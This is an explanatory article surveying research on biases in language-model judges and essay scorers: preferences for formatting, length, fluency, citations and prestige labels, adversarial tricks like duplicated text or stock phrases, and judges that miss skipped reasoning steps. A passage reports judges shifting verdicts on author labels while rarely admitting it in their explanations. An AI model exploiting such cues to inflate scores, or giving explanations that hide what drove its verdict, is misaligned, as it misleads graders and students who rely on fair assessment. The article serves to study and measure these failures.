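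Neural networks learned their own scoring features from marked essays, but they could still give nonsense high marks. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that two neural scorers gave one nonsense BABEL essay 22 and 18 out of 30. One of them counted rare words such as "legerdemain" against the essay, so fancy vocabulary doesn't explain the mark it gave. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) fooled even a scorer built on DeBERTa, a small language model, just by pasting each essay's text in twice.

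ChatGPT noticed that something was wrong with BABEL's prose in an informal test described in *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a post on the education blog Curmudgucation. It called a passage "semantically unstable", though it also credited the nonexistent writer with a desire for "philosophical density". The test didn't include scoring, so it doesn't show what mark the passage would have received.

Readable but wrong answers are a more realistic worry for model judges than gibberish. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) studied how crowd workers, experts and language models compared answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues (2025) also concluded that model judges give style more weight than factuality and safety.

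"Style" covers several surface features, and a judge can be sensitive to one but not the others. Formatting is the layout of a text, such as headings and bullet points. Length bias is a preference for more words even when they add nothing. Fluency is harder to define, because researchers use the word both for well-made sentences and for sentences that follow on from one another.

### Formatting and length

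Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured formatting and length separately with matched pairs. The formatting test used 50 answers, each in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullets and bold type. Five judges compared the versions in both orders. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{prefers formatted}) - P(\text{prefers plain})$$

so a judge that always declared a tie would score 0. If a judge never declared a tie, a score of +0.76 would mean that it chose the formatted version 88 times in 100. For the length test, Soumik had a language model expand short answers, from an average of 64 words to 178, without adding new facts. A positive length score means that the judge preferred the longer version.

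| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias | Chose formatted version in the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two human readers | not tested | not tested | 57% |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. But that test used identical answers, which makes a tie an easy verdict. The older test by Zheng and colleagues used similar but not identical answers and was harder to pass.

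Some of the preference for formatting could be reasonable, since headings and bullets can make an answer easier to use. To check this, Soumik and one other person chose which version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted one 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of pairs, little more than chance. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 97%, is far outside that range, but Llama, at 73%, is barely outside it. Two readers are also too few to represent readers in general.

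The formatting bias varied by subject, from +0.40 to +1.00 for factual questions and from −0.45 to +0.40 for creative writing. Soumik didn't test analytical essays. If every student in a class submits plain prose, formatting bias can't favour any of them, but it could matter a great deal when a judge compares a student's essay with a chatbot's report full of headings and bullets.

Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred formatted answers but showed no preference for padded ones, which is why it helps to measure formatting and length separately. Its length score of −0.12 could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error with 50 pairs is roughly 0.2 to 0.3. In another test, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version, in 88 to 100% of cases, so they could tell when the extra words mattered.

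Stronger models did not always have less length bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in the test and had nearly the highest length bias. The prompt also affected the bias. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and Soumik combined the verdicts from both orders. All these results come from April to June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the five judges.

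*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) provides the best evidence that a newer system can ignore length. They tested a scorer, built on GPT-5-series models, that marks short answers about situations such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. The language models identify features of an answer, such as signs of collaboration, and a regression then weights those features to predict a mark from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan added text to 545 real answers, which originally averaged 54 words.

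| Text added | Average words | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66.0 | 3.28 |
| The whole answer again | 107.4 | 2.82 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average mark. Duplicating the answer lowered the average mark by 0.29 points. By contrast, Walsh and Ivan note that duplication raised marks from the DeBERTa scorer by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Adding the stock phrase raised the mark by 0.17 points, a small gain, but one that a student could get by memorising the phrase.

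This is good evidence that length bias is avoidable, but it covers one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. The company designed the scorer to ignore writing quality. The scorer also combines narrow features with a regression, which is quite different from asking a chatbot to mark a 2,000-word essay out of 100. Length and vocabulary can still correlate with marks when models grade university essays.

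### Fluent sentences and coherent reasoning

The same scorer was fairly insensitive to sentence style. Walsh and Ivan used a language model to rewrite the answers at different reading levels, changing the vocabulary and sentence length but keeping the meaning. The average mark rose from 2.89 for versions at an American third-grade level to 3.22 for versions at a first-year university level. The difference may not all be bias, since the simplest versions were also the shortest and may have lost some content. Spelling mattered even less. Altering 30% of characters at random, which makes a sentence barely legible, lowered the average mark only from 3.11 to 2.98.

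*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and Llama, both general-purpose models, took account of spelling and grammar mistakes when scoring essays. Doing so is a fault only if the rubric doesn't ask for correct English.

Coherence between sentences has a much larger effect. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether answers to short factual questions, such as when Toyota first came to the United States, were correct. Each judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the answering model's reasoning. In the main experiment, the answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and only 23.2% were correct.

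Showing the reasoning affected weak and strong judges differently. Qwen3-8B accepted about 50% of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and 86% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, used the reasoning to find mistakes, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%. But it also became too strict, and the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

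These comparisons don't isolate fluency, because reasoning also contains information. Tu and colleagues therefore inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth takes 365 days to orbit the Sun. The percentages below are the shares of answers each judge accepted. In this part of the study, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Answer only | With reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
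|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, the digression at the start cancelled the whole effect of showing the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly everything, including more than 95% of the correct answers. Llama3-8B was the only model whose verdicts hardly changed. The inserted facts had no bearing on whether an answer was right, so the experiment is causal evidence that coherence affects verdicts about correctness.

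The result is harder to apply to essays. Each inserted sentence was fluent, so the experiment tested the coherence of the reasoning rather than the elegance of its sentences. It also made normal reasoning worse, so it can't show that extra polish would make a judge more generous. And an essay that opens with four irrelevant facts is a worse essay, so a judge should lower its mark. The concern for essay grading is fluent reasoning that contains a mistake, like the reasoning that led Qwen3-8B to accept so many wrong answers.

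### Human and AI literature reviews

Literature reviews resemble humanities essays more than short factual answers do, because a good review has to organise a field and argue for what is missing. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared anonymous drafts in pairs, and their roughly 3,000 judgements were converted into chess-style ratings. Human drafts rated highest for overall usefulness, with 1,669 points, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 1,449. In comparisons between AI and human drafts that had a winner, the AI draft won 23% of the time.

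Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with no examples of expert verdicts. Its choices resulted in a rating of 2,490 for GPT-5.2 and 310 for the human drafts. The human drafts ranked eighth of ten, ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The judge was much better at ranking the AI systems. When the human drafts are left out, the judge's and experts' published ratings put the remaining nine systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97, so the judge's problem was mainly with human writing. A benchmark that compares only AI systems could miss this kind of error, but the error would matter a great deal to a student whose essay was competing with AI-written ones.

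Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistakes model-like fluency for quality, but they did not test this, for example by having a model rewrite the human drafts without changing their content. Differences in the instructions may also have contributed. The experts' guidelines warned against giving too much weight to surface fluency, treating more citations as better coverage, and accepting generic suggestions for future research. The judge's prompt contained the same questions but none of these warnings.

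Other judges came closer to the experts. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation with the expert ratings of 0.467 for Qwen3-235B, 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all without expert examples. The published ratings for Qwen3-235B give 0.64 instead. But even a correlation of 0.8 doesn't rule out a serious bias against human writing. A judge that moved the human drafts from first place to sixth and otherwise kept the experts' order would still have a correlation of 0.82.

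### Possible causes

Editing a text can show that a judge responds to bullet points or digressions, but not why. The three main possible causes are a preference for text that the judge finds predictable, for text that resembles its own output, and for text with the features that people rewarded during training. None of the experiments above varied one of these causes while holding the others fixed, so the evidence for each is indirect.

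Predictability has a standard measure, perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word, or piece of a word, in a text. For a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) calculated perplexity for texts that people had already scored. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict the text, which tends to be the case with conventional, fluent prose. On criteria related to textual quality, such as fluency, scores based on perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human scores, slightly higher than the 0.44 for scores that language models gave when asked.

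Those figures don't establish that judges simply reward predictable text, though they are often a reason to suspect it. Both are correlations with human scores, and two measures that correlate with the same human scores at 0.51 and 0.44 needn't correlate with each other at all. Perplexity was also a poor guide to reasoning. On a collection of step-by-step solutions, it had a correlation of only 0.16 with human scores, compared with 0.39 for judges that had a full rubric. The spelling experiment is further evidence against the idea that judges reward predictability, at least for the scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested. Random letters make a text very hard to predict, yet the marks barely moved until more than 30% of the characters had changed. A direct test would rewrite essays to be more or less predictable, have readers confirm that the argument was the same, and see whether the marks changed.

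These studies offer little evidence that judges prefer their own output. Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge each answer straight after writing it. It accepted 61.4% of its answers this way and 61.7% when acting as a separate judge, while the larger Qwen3-32B accepted 65.1% of the same answers. In LitReview Arena, Qwen3-235B ranked its own model's drafts fifth, while experts ranked them seventh. This may reflect some favouritism, but the judge clearly preferred GPT-5.2's drafts.

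Judges may share a preference for AI writing in general, which would explain the low rating of the human drafts better than self-preference does. Qwen3-235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on about 75% of verdicts about overall usefulness, but with the experts on only 61%. However, the two models could also agree because both respond to headings, length or some other surface feature that AI drafts happen to have.

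Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences, so judges could have learned to favor polish from people. Wu and Aji found that human raters can favor it too. The main difficulty with this explanation is that judges in the formatting test had a much stronger preference for formatting than the two human readers did. But training could exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose people choose the formatted version 57 times in 100. A judge that always picks the answer people are more likely to choose, and detects no other difference between the two, will pick the formatted version every time. To test this explanation, researchers could train two copies of the same model on human preferences, balancing the formatting of the preferred answers for only one of them, and compare the copies as judges.

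## Do a confident tone and many citations raise the score?

A confident tone and a list of references are reasonable signs of knowledge, because people who know a subject can often state things firmly and name their sources. Both are also easy to add without changing the argument. But unlike bold type, they can alter the content, since a hedge can change what a sentence claims and a reference can lead to evidence.

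### Confidence and hedging

The broadest data on tone come from *JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026. Researchers at Meta and three universities had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked an overall winner. In separate requests, it decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including assertiveness, hedging and correctness. It made each attribute comparison twice, with the answers in both orders, and the result counted only if it was the same both times. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each judge's own choices:

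$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if the judge found more of attribute *k* in answer A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no stable verdict. The weight $w_k$ is how much attribute *k* counts in the judge's choices, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. For 19 of the judges, the regressions correctly predicted an average of about 82% of verdicts on pairs not used to fit them.

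The table shows the average size of the weights, scaled so that an average attribute scores 1. The last column instead shows how often the answer with more of an attribute was labelled the better one in the datasets. Those labels came from people, AI systems or benchmark answers.

| Attribute | Importance in judges' verdicts | Match with the datasets' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 3.94 | 78.8% |
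| Calibration | 1.94 | 75.2% |
| Acknowledgement of limitations | 1.04 | 58.5% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 65.2% |
| Qualification | 0.64 | 64.6% |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 64.9% |
| Hedging | 0.57 | 54.3% |
| Evidence use | 0.54 | 65.1% |

Assertiveness ranks 62nd of the 87 attributes and has about a sixth of the importance of a correct final answer. The importance figures ignore the sign of the weights, so they don't show whether judges reward or penalize assertiveness. In the labels, the more assertive answer won about as often as the more qualified one. These results are compatible, because an answer can state its main claim firmly and still qualify the details. Better answers may also have more of every attribute.

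Calibration, the match between how confident an answer sounds and how confident it should be, had one of the larger weights, which was positive on average. But when two judges had chosen different winners, they agreed on which answer was more hedged in 89% of comparisons and on which was better calibrated in only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Judges therefore agree much more about whether an answer sounds cautious than about whether its caution is justified. Some may also call an answer well calibrated because they already prefer it.

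None of this shows whether hedging lowers a correct answer's score, because the answers in each pair differed in many other ways. A direct test would add "I may be wrong, but" to a correct answer and have the judge score both versions. If the question has a single right answer and the rubric covers only correctness, any drop in score would be bias.

A hedge may be part of an essay's claim. "Print probably helped the rebels" needs less evidence than "print helped the rebels", so a judge should object if a writer drops the "probably" without adding evidence. Judges often miss such changes, as Chen and colleagues found when they edited scientific claims.

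### Presence, relevance and support

A judge can give credit for a citation because it is there, because its source is on the right subject, or because the source supports the claim. Suppose a historian writes that printing caused a revolt and cites a real book about local printers. If the book shows only that presses spread before the revolt, the citation is present and relevant but doesn't support the claim.

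AI-written research reports often cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. A program matched each citation to the sentences it accompanied and fetched the cited page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the stated facts. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and the judge rated 93.7% of the pages relevant, but it found that only 47.7% of the citations supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 95.7% relevant and 76.8% supported.

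More research made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, its share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. For both models, over 92% of links still worked and over 92% of pages were still relevant.

The method probably overstates the failures somewhat, because it treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it and counts a claim as unsupported if the judge is uncertain. Even so, a judge that rewards working links to relevant pages would give the 2-call and 150-call reports nearly the same score.

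### The number and variety of citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined which citation features are associated with winning answers. The study used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers choose between AI answers to scientific questions, and 169 from a similar dataset, ResearchQA. Four open models judged the same pairs. The human readers could consult the cited sources, but the models saw only the answers. The models' prompt told them to consider "appropriate use of citations".

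The regression separated the number of citations from their variety, which Hou and colleagues measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer with four citations has an entropy of 2 if each goes to a different source, about 0.81 if three go to one source and one to another, and 0 if all four go to the same source. The regression also held constant the length of each answer and how much of its content was missing from the other answer.

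On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in variety went with a rise in an answer's chance of winning of 1.8 percentage points among human readers and 5.2 to 7.5 points among the models. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations went with a fall of 3.5 points among human readers, 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B and 12.8 for Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically as a judge. For Gemma and Qwen, the number of citations had no clear effect.

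Having more citations did not by itself raise the score, although citing a new source usually increases both the number of citations and the variety of sources. These are correlations, and an answer with varied sources may also be better researched in ways that the controls missed. Every answer in the analysis had at least one citation, so the results can't show whether judges prefer some citations to none.

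People and models differed most over errors in the references. In some ResearchQA answers, a citation in the text had no entry in the reference list, or an entry had no citation in the text. Among human readers, an increase of one standard deviation in such mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. None of the four models clearly penalized them.

Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. Scrambling the words in the titles, moving publication years into the future or replacing them with wrong past years made every model less likely to choose the answer, by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles, which would send readers to the wrong papers, lowered its chances by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically significant for only two models.

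The models also penalized wrong past years more than future years, perhaps because random past years made the research look old, although a future publication date is obviously impossible. The reference lists clearly affected the scores, but the penalties did not match how serious the errors were.

### Source labels on unchanged answers

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested whether LLM judges prefer answers with citations to answers without them. They copied plain answers and added source titles, reference markers or blocks of quoted evidence to the copies. The additions contained no new facts, so the right verdict is a tie if judging only on content. On 200 pairs built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited copy 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. No judge preferred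 the plain version more than 0.3% of the time, and nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties.

Zhao and colleagues added the parts of the citation display separately to find the cause. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that favored the altered copy minus the percentage that favored the plain answer.

| What the copy added | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
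| Full citation display | +74.2 | +51.5 | +46.8 |
| Source titles or labels only | +58.8 | +28.2 | +9.5 |
| Evidence text without sources | −83.8 | −1.2 | −16.5 |
| Citation layout without evidence | −48.0 | −2.0 | +11.8 |
| Sentence numbers only | −4.5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Padding without citations | −99.5 | −99.8 | −92.2 |

The padded copies lost almost every time, so length is not the cause. Source labels had a large effect on GPT-5.5 and a smaller one on Claude, while DeepSeek responded mainly to the full display. GPT-5.5 usually rejected a copy that added evidence text without sources, but usually preferred one that added both evidence text and source labels.

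Preferring the cited version can be reasonable, because a named source gives the reader something to check and the prompt asked only which answer was better overall. If a rubric gives marks for traceable evidence, the cited version deserves them. The preference is a bias when it raises the mark for reasoning, which was identical in both versions.

These results are consistent with Hou and colleagues' results if judges reward visible sources but give little or no extra credit for citing the same ones repeatedly. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies used different judges and tasks.

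### The cost of telling judges to ignore citations

One remedy is to instruct the judge to disregard citations. When Zhao and colleagues gave judges strict instructions to do so, at least 99.8% of verdicts on the identical answers became ties. They then tested whether judges with these instructions could still recognise a real difference.

For this they built 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out part of the support. One question asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, and both answers said Coahuila, Mexico. The answer with citations gave evidence about the Mascogos, who live there, but left out their link to the Black Seminoles. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

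The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer as the instructions became stricter. The instructions are paraphrased.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish unless they add needed information | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 97% |
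| Put correctness first, then use completeness of support as a tiebreaker | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 43% |
| Declare a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% | 52% |

Almost all the lost verdicts became ties, so the judges had stopped distinguishing the better-supported answer rather than gone back to favouring citations. The collapse in the last row is unsurprising, because that prompt, which Zhao and colleagues included as a stress test, tells the judge to ignore differences in support. The row above is more worrying, because its prompt explicitly allows the judge to prefer the more complete answer, yet Claude declared a tie in 28.5% of cases and Gemma in 57%.

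The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On 50 pairs of financial calculations, where the weaker answer skipped a step in the arithmetic, Claude chose the complete answer 94% of the time with the same prompt, but DeepSeek did so only 46% of the time.

A mild warning may be enough to stop judges from choosing vaguer answers that have citations. In another 100 pairs, the cited answer was only slightly vaguer than the plain one, and human annotators nearly always called a tie. With no warning, GPT-5.5 chose the vaguer cited answer 50.5% of the time, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%. With the mildest warning, shown in the second row of the table, all three figures fell to zero, and no judge in the table did more than 3 percentage points worse on the pairs with missing support.

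The first row of the table is also encouraging, because citations almost never led a judge to prefer an answer with a missing step. However, each judge saw the complete answer alongside the incomplete one, which makes the omission easier to spot than in a single essay. Zhao and colleagues also built the pairs partly from templates, and acknowledge that patterns in the wording may have shown the judges which answer had been altered.

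They recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting the task in two. In the first step, a model removes the citation display and records each answer's claims, reasoning and missing support. In the second, it compares only these records. Five judges then chose the complete answer in 96.5 to 100% of cases. The method costs more than five times as much as a single judgement. The first step may also do much of the judging, since it already lists missing support.

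### Do judges admit what influenced them?

If judges mentioned such cues in their explanations, a teacher could spot the bias by reading them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this with labels about authors and dates instead of citations. They gave six older judge models 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, with labels saying, for example, that one text was by a human expert and the other was from an unknown source. Then they swapped the labels. If a judge chose the first text 60% of the time when it had the "expert" label and 42% when the other text had it, the shift would be 18 percentage points.

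GPT-4o's choices shifted by that much when it judged factual explanations with these labels, and it never mentioned the labels in its justifications. With "human" in place of "expert", the shift was 7 points. Education labels had much larger effects when the judges assessed stories. Labelling one author educated and the other uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 65, but they mentioned the label in only 13% and 1.5% of their justifications. Across all labels and judges, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual explanations, and judges mentioned the labels in about 2% of their justifications for stories and 10% for factual explanations. Like stories, humanities essays lack a single correct answer, so the result for stories may be more relevant to them, although an essay's argument gives a judge more to assess than a story's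 style does.

A label can also appear in a judge's explanations but have little effect on its choices. The authors' ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations for factual texts, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

Judges' explanations mentioned citations much more often than an author's education, perhaps because citations look like a legitimate merit. In the explanations that Zhao and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash referred to sources or citations every time they preferred the cited copy. But GPT-5.5 also mentioned them in 96.5% of its explanations for ties on HotpotQA pairs. Explanations are therefore a poor test of what influenced a verdict. Swapping the label and checking whether the verdict changes is much more reliable.

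### Authority and prestige inside the model

Researchers can also look for traces of these cues in a judge's internal calculations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven kinds of cue, including authority and prestige. For authority, they had a language model insert a plausible academic citation into an answer. For prestige, they put a model's name before the answer, such as "GPT-4:" to suggest a strong author or "GPT-2:" to suggest a weak one. Judges then scored each answer from 1 to 10.

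As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states for original and altered answers in three open models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each kind of cue moved the hidden state in a characteristic direction, and these directions became more distinct in later layers. To test whether a direction affected the marks, they added it to the hidden state **h** at one layer:

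$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Here **v** is the direction associated with a cue, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Adding **v** while the judge read an unaltered answer, without the cue, reproduced the biased marks. Subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer moved the marks back towards their original level. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

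The experiment shows that changing these directions is enough to change the marks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the judge normally relies on them when it reads a citation or a famous name. They estimated the directions from cases where the cue had clearly changed the mark, and tested the correction on answers that had lost marks because of a negative cue. The results are therefore stronger evidence about unfair penalties, such as the one for a "GPT-2:" label, than about undeserved credit for an added citation.

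The hidden states also helped to predict when a negative cue would lower a mark. On three benchmarks not used to fit it, a simple predictor based on these directions had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it would correctly rank an answer that lost marks against one that didn't 82% of the time. A predictor that used only the text had an AUC of about 0.63. This check requires access to the hidden states, which companies don't usually provide for commercial judges.

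## Do judges notice when an argument skips a step?

The invented paragraph about the revolt concludes that "without print there would have been no revolt", but its evidence shows only that presses spread beforehand. A judge can mishandle this gap in three ways. It may not detect the gap, even when asked whether the conclusion follows. It may detect the gap when asked that question but ignore it when asked only to mark the essay. Or it may point out the gap in its comments and still give a high mark. Few experiments separate these failures, so interpreting their results requires knowing what the judge was asked to do.

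### Nonsense reasoning in short answers

Lukassen and colleagues used 500 questions from school maths, competition maths and science for the fallacy oversight test. In this test, a judge should stop preferring the better of two answers once that answer's reasoning no longer makes sense. The first two judges in the table are from the original 2024 benchmark, and the other five are 2026 models.

| Judge | Changed its verdict (the correct reaction) | Flaws overlooked beyond chance, per 100 |
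|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95% | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93% | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 10 |

Recent judges catch most skipped steps, as did the older GPT-4o. Among the 2026 language models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash met the study's criterion for a bias. The eight typed decision models changed their verdicts in 88 to 99% of cases, and only Clef Flash met the criterion. The judges' instructions mentioned qualities such as accuracy and depth but didn't tell them to check the logic.

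The true number of misses may be even lower, because the test counts a missed flaw when a judge preferred the other answer both before and after the edit, even though the final verdict is right. GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the other answer in about 6% of the unedited pairs, which could explain most of the 8% of its verdicts that didn't change.

However, the flaws were blatant. The prompt used to create them specified "completely chaotic and incorrect" reasoning. In one example, the task is to work out the price of a pen from the price of a book. The damaged answer reaches the correct price of $1 by invoking unicorn horns, the riddle of the Sphinx and a dragon's scale. A judge could reject this for its style without following the arithmetic. The 2026 judges also favoured sound answers less often when only the tone was supposed to change. After a model rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone,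 the share of verdicts in its favour fell by 55 to 77 percentage points. The fallacy test therefore shows that current judges rarely reward gibberish for a correct conclusion, but it does not show that they would spot one missing step in a sensible paragraph.

### Wrong and missing steps in mathematics

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, planted subtler flaws in copies of 450 solutions to competition maths problems. Human annotators had marked every step of the original solutions as correct, and the median solution had 13 steps. In one set of copies, a language model rewrote one middle step so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". In another set, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and left the rest unchanged.

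Three models from 2025 acted as judges. In the easier test, a judge received one step and everything before it, and had to decide whether the step followed. In the harder test, it received a whole solution and had to locate the error, if there was one. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
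| Single step: wrong steps caught | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: correct steps rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: correct solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: error located exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

The judges caught most wrong steps, but false alarms make their warnings much less useful. Suppose 20 of 100 solutions contain an error. At these rates, o4-mini would flag about 19 of the 20, but also about 32 of the 80 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

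The judges had more trouble noticing missing steps. They scored each shortened solution from 0 to 4 for completeness. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, which removes six steps from a 13-step solution, the average scores were still 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 3.29 from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 from o4-mini. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.17 when it could also see the original solution and the deleted steps, and these scores served as the reference. The judges were also poor at telling which solutions had lost more. Their scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.33 at most, and DeepSeek's showed essentially no correlation when only 10% of the middle steps were missing.

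The reference scores came from a model rather than from mathematicians, which weakens this evidence. Deleting a step also doesn't always create a logical gap, since a competent reader can often supply a missing line of algebra. Even so, all three judges were too generous at every level of deletion.

One likely reason is that a wrong step is on the page and may contradict something before it, whereas a judge has to infer that a step is missing. The judge may fill in the step without noticing that the writer left it out. *LogicGraph* (2026) calls this gap-filling bias. In its example, a solution to a logic puzzle combines two facts to reach a conclusion but never cites the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it.

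A formal checker would be far too strict for a history essay, where readers rightly supply premises that everyone would grant. But it is a problem when an LLM judge supplies a premise the writer needed to defend, such as the claim that the rebels had no other way to spread their message.

Readers cannot tell whether the judges checked a step from their explanations alone. When o4-mini caught a bad step, it used phrases such as "does not follow" or "contradicts prior context", but when it accepted a bad step, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or is "a valid next step". A teacher who read only the comments accepting bad steps would think o4-mini had checked them carefully.

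The wording of the steps mattered too. The altered steps that o4-mini caught had a higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed (0.235 against 0.139). The few that all three judges missed were mostly plausible-sounding changes in ordinary language. This suggests that judges may miss more flawed steps in essays, which are written in ordinary language.

### A looser threshold or weaker discrimination

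A judge may catch fewer errors because it has become worse at recognising them, or because it has become readier to accept any answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), a study of 14 multimodal models, which can read images as well as text. The models judged answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause mistakes. 96 of the answers were wrong and 84 were correct.

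Each answer stayed the same but came with either no explanation, a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

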